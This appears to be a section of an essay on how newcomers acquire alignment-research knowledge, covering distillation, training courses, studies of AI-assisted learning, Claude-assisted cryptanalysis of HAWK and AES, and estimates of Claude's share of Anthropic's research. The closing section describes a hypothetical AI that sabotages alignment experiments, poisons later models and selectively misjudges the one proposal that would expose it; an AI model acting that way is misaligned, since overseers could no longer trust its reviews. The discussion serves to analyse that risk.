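### Who can tell whether the parts fit?

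Someone has to notice problems like this. Irving wants the Alignment Project to act as "glue", so that people working on one part know how it connects to the others. Making these connections requires less knowledge than doing every part, but more than most specialists have. For example, someone combining a theorem about oversight with a probe needs to understand what the theorem assumes about the model and whether the probe can check those assumptions.

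Specialists have trouble finding mistakes in how their parts fit together, because each part can be correct by the standards of its own field. A learning theorist may assume that errors occur at random, while a security researcher may assume that attackers choose where to strike. Each assumption is normal in its field, so neither specialist would have reason to object until someone compared the two.

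Dividing the work therefore moves some of the inherited burden to the people who translate problems and combine the answers. This can still save a lot of effort, since one good translator can serve many specialists. But few people know both alignment and complexity theory, and checking other people's projects leaves them less time for their own.

### Paying off research debt

In a 2017 essay, Chris Olah and Shan Carter used the term "research debt" for the effort people waste when researchers explain their results badly. The causes include poor writing, ideas nobody has thought through properly, awkward notation and the number of papers readers have to sort through. They wanted more researchers to work on distillation, which means making existing ideas easier to understand, and wanted the research community to reward it as a contribution of its own.

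Their argument is partly arithmetic. An author explains a result once, but every reader has to make the effort to understand it. If *n* people read a paper, the total effort is

time spent explaining + *n* × time each reader needs.

Suppose a paper takes 20 hours to understand, and another 100 hours of work on the explanation would halve that. The extra work saves time overall if more than 10 people read the paper. With 300 readers, it saves them 3,000 hours in total. Alignment is a small field, so some specialised results may have too few readers to justify the work. But the case for it is very strong when most newcomers have to learn the material.

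The author spends the 100 hours, but other people get the benefit. Employers and funders mostly reward new results, so authors have little reason to explain old ones. *Distill*, the online journal that published the essay, was founded to give clear explanations more recognition. It stopped publishing new work in 2021, and its editors cited burnout. Wentworth's teams address this problem on a small scale by making distillation one person's job.

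Better writing lets people learn the same material faster. Better concepts can reduce how much they have to learn, as when Mermin found that computer scientists needed only a small part of quantum mechanics. Reducing the material is more valuable but requires much deeper knowledge, because someone has to work out what learners can safely skip. If that person leaves out something important, everyone who relies on the explanation will have the same gap.

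### What a month of teaching can do

Several courses now teach the basics of alignment research directly. Levine recommends ARENA for engineering and the Iliad Intensive for theory. ARENA is a four-to-five-week in-person course in London that covers topics such as transformers, interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluation. Its exercises are also free online. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long, full-time course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists.

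ARENA takes four to five weeks at 40 hours a week, or 160 to 200 hours in total, which is about as long as the first stage of Neel Nanda's timetable or slightly longer. Someone who can already program can realistically learn the standard tools in that time. A course can save time by putting the material in a sensible order and giving students someone to ask when they get stuck.

The Iliad Intensive's month of theory takes about 160 hours, roughly as long as one of the 24 core subjects in Wentworth's study guide, so it can't replace the other 23. It can show people who already know a lot of mathematics which parts matter for alignment and what the open questions are. Such courses, like mentoring programmes, are quick because their students did most of the learning earlier.

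There is little good evidence on how much these courses speed people up. ARENA's organisers survey participants and follow what they do next, but nobody seems to have compared participants with similar people who worked through the free exercises on their own. If ARENA has more qualified applicants than places, its organisers could admit some by lottery and compare how much useful research the admitted and rejected applicants had produced a year later.

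Courses also work best for material that experts already understand well. Teachers know how to explain a transformer or a linear probe, and students can check whether their code runs. Noticing that a theorem leaves out the safety question is much harder to teach, because alignment researchers often disagree about whether it does. For now, people mostly learn this skill by working with someone more experienced.

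## Does AI assistance remove the burden?

A newcomer with no experienced colleague to ask can ask a language model instead. The model might explain a parent field, do specialist work the newcomer never learned to do, or advise on which research is worth doing. In the earlier sum for learning time, better teaching reduces *T*, the time to master a parent field. A model that does the specialist work reduces *s*, the share of the field the newcomer has to learn.

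The newcomer in the first example who needed half of each of two parent fields took four and a half years to prepare. A tutor who cut all study time by a quarter would bring that down to about three years and four months. If a model instead did most of the work in one field, so that the newcomer needed only 5 per cent of it, the total would fall to about two years and eight months. Advice on research directions isn't part of this calculation, because people mostly learn to judge directions by doing research.

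### Asking a model to explain

Neel Nanda's September 2025 guide for newcomers to interpretability recommends using language models throughout. He says the models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, so they are most useful to someone entering an unfamiliar field. He advises newcomers to give the model the paper or source code they are asking about, and to explain each technique back to it until it has no corrections. Because models tend to flatter users, he suggests presenting the explanation as someone else's and asking for help criticising it. He also warns that this advice will date quickly.

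Nanda was struck by how much better his MATS fellows from six months before were than those from a year before, and he credited much of the improvement to better language models. This doesn't necessarily show that models are good tutors. The remark comes from his advice on writing research code, and the fellows may have got more done because models wrote and fixed their programs, without learning any faster. MATS had also become much more selective since its early cohorts, so the later fellows may have been stronger to begin with.

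### A quiz without the assistant

To find out what people have learned with a model's help, researchers have to test them without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 software developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions, and half worked without one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

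The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15 per cent of 27. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70 per cent of the time.

The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

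How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
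| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the developers without AI. But they chose how to use the assistant, so they may already have been more curious or more able than the others.

Other trials have found opposite average effects of AI on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 people in which those who had an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it. Most of that gain remained a week later. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, those who had AI help did about 0.42 standard deviations worse when they later worked alone. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished text or solutions.

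None of these experiments shows how long it takes to learn a parent field with a good AI tutor. Spending an hour learning a new library is very different from taking a course in logic, and GPT-4o was already an old model when Shen and Tamkin's paper came out. A newer model could explain things better, but it could also do more of the work from a single instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from assistants that they need to ask fewer questions.

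AI can at least remove delays that teach nothing useful. In Shen and Tamkin's 20-person pilot, the AI group finished faster, and several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. Everyone in the main study got syntax hints, and the AI group was no longer significantly faster. Newcomers to alignment face many similar delays and would lose little by letting a model handle them. But even in the pilot, the AI group did much worse on the quiz.

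### An attack on HAWK

The developers who had the assistant write all their code finished first and learned little. If the assistant will always be available, they may not have needed to learn more. Cryptography is a demanding test of this idea because the specialist work normally takes years of training.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says that HAWK's designers include researchers at the university and at the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one researcher working with the model Claude Mythos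 Preview had found a much better attack on it.

HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding a rotation that carries one lattice onto another. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and HAWK's lattices have hundreds of dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. The model found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security.

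The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattice-based cryptography. They mostly advised the model on project management, such as how to track ideas and which software to use to check calculations. The central idea came from two copies of the model working together. One rejected it too early as infeasible, and the other worked out how to use it.

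Anthropic could check the attack by running it. It also consulted academics and sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication. This is strong confirmation, because the designers knew the scheme well and had good reason to hope the attack would fail.

A researcher who had never specialised in lattices therefore led a discovery that specialists had missed. But the researcher was hardly a beginner, and few newcomers could spend $100,000 on one problem. HAWK also met the conditions for an easy start better than most alignment problems do, because the target was precisely defined, the model could test its ideas on a computer, and nobody disputes whether a recovered key is correct.

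### A week to find, a month to check

Anthropic's other main result was harder to check. It concerned AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic by scrambling data in ten or more rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. For a seven-round version, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

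A second researcher had set up software in which the model could propose ideas and test them. At first the model kept reporting that the cipher had been studied so heavily that nothing easy was left to find. The researcher used no advanced cryptography in replying, and mostly told the model to keep the same target and look for something worth publishing.

Nobody can run this attack, because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and their encrypted versions, so people had to check the reasoning instead. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it worked. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the result and write the paper. That equals at least two university courses, at the 150 hours per subject used earlier for John Wentworth's syllabus.

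These researchers took on part of the inherited burden after the discovery instead of before it. This is still an improvement, because they already had a promising result and knew which part of cryptography to study. A student working through Wentworth's list may never use much of what they learn. But each new result that nobody can test by running it may require another month of study. Anthropic says its staff are reaching the limits of their knowledge and have spent most of their time on this project checking the model's work.

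An expert on AES would presumably have needed much less than a month. If models produce many such results, cryptography may need more specialists to check them, even if it needs fewer to discover them. The same could happen in theoretical alignment. Software can check that the conclusion of a formal proof follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to decide whether the assumptions describe the AI system people are worried about.

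Experimental alignment is easier to check because researchers can repeat the experiments, and models can now do much of that work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result doesn't show that it was interpreted correctly. A lie detector could have the same accuracy on a second run even if half of the supposed lies were sincere mistakes.

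Newcomers can probably hand programming over to AI more safely than any other part of the inherited burden. Anthropic found that people in every major occupation who used its coding tool succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers, judging by evidence such as passing tests, though the engineers may have attempted harder tasks. People who knew more about the subject of the task succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. These results suggest that a philosopher who wants to run experiments on language models should spend less time learning to program and more time gaining a moderate understanding of deep learning.

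### How much research does Claude lead?

HAWK and AES are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so they don't show how much of an ordinary research job a model can do. The company released a broader estimate in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

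A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A task counts as led by Claude if Claude does most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

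The estimate depends heavily on Claude's assessment of its own role. It covers AI development in general, so the share for alignment research could be quite different. The supervisors were Anthropic's own staff, so the estimate indicates how much work experienced people can hand over to a model, but a newcomer might not notice when the same model goes wrong.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most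 of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes the estimate difficult for others to check.

Faster research also gives later newcomers more to learn. By Benjamin Jones's count, the yearly number of journal articles was already doubling about every 13 years. If AI doubled that growth rate, the number would double every six and a half years. After that time, newcomers who had to read the same share of the literature would need as long as newcomers do now, even with a tutor that halved the time needed to understand each article. This is only an illustration, because METR measured improvements in AI models, not the growth of the literature.

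Newcomers may not have to read the same share of a large literature, since a model can search it and pick out the relevant parts. The growth in depth would then matter mainly for the knowledge people need to judge the model's output.

### Choosing what to work on

Most newcomers rely on a mentor to tell them which questions are worth asking. Anthropic has tested whether a model could give similar advice. The Decoder reports that the company took 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had gone on an unhelpful detour, and compared the researcher's next step with one proposed by a model. The model's step was better in 64 per cent of cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* dates this result to April 2026 and gives the figure for the previous November as 51 per cent. With only 129 cases, the true rate could be from about 56 to 72 per cent.

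This test favours the model because it includes only moments when the researcher made a poor choice. A club player could often improve on a chess champion's worst blunders, yet would still lose to the champion. A fairer test would also include moments when the researcher chose well, and count how often the model's advice made things worse.

Choosing the next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for a year. Feedback on a whole project comes much more slowly, and alignment researchers may never agree on whether the project was worth doing. A model trained on the field's papers might also repeat the field's fashions. If someone had asked it for a project when sparse autoencoders were popular, it could easily have suggested another small improvement to them.

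Better models could even make it harder for newcomers to start. If a model can run a mentor's experiments overnight, the mentor has less reason to take on a fellow. People would then be needed mainly to choose questions and check answers, skills that take longer to learn than running experiments. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Newcomers might finish a first project sooner but take longer to contribute something a model could not have done without them.

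### Can newcomers trust the model's advice?

A flawed method for making AI safe could look sound for years, so a newcomer who relies on a model to judge alignment research may not notice when the model recommends one. The researcher working on HAWK did not have this problem, because anyone can see that an attack has failed if it doesn't recover the key. The model might also have the fault that the method was supposed to catch.

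*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of later models. Such a system could judge 99 proposals fairly and raise a plausible objection only to the one that would have exposed it. A newcomer who checked ten of the 100 reviews at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the dishonest one, and might not recognise it even if it was in the sample.

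This danger is greatest in Adversaria, Geoffrey Irving's world of AI systems that work against their overseers. In Basinland, a model wouldn't aim its mistakes at the decisions that matter most, so comparing several models' answers would catch many of the mistakes, though models trained on similar text could still share blind spots. Newcomers can't find out which world they are in by asking the model.

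Neither lie detectors nor debate can yet establish whether a model is being honest. Someone who hasn't studied the relevant parent field would be especially easy to fool with the kind of overcomplicated argument that Beth Barnes saw win debates.

Newcomers can reduce the risk by using AI mainly for work whose results they can test, and by focusing their own study on what they need to know to check the rest. Anthropic argues that people who use AI to write code still need the skills to catch its errors. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, however, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors.
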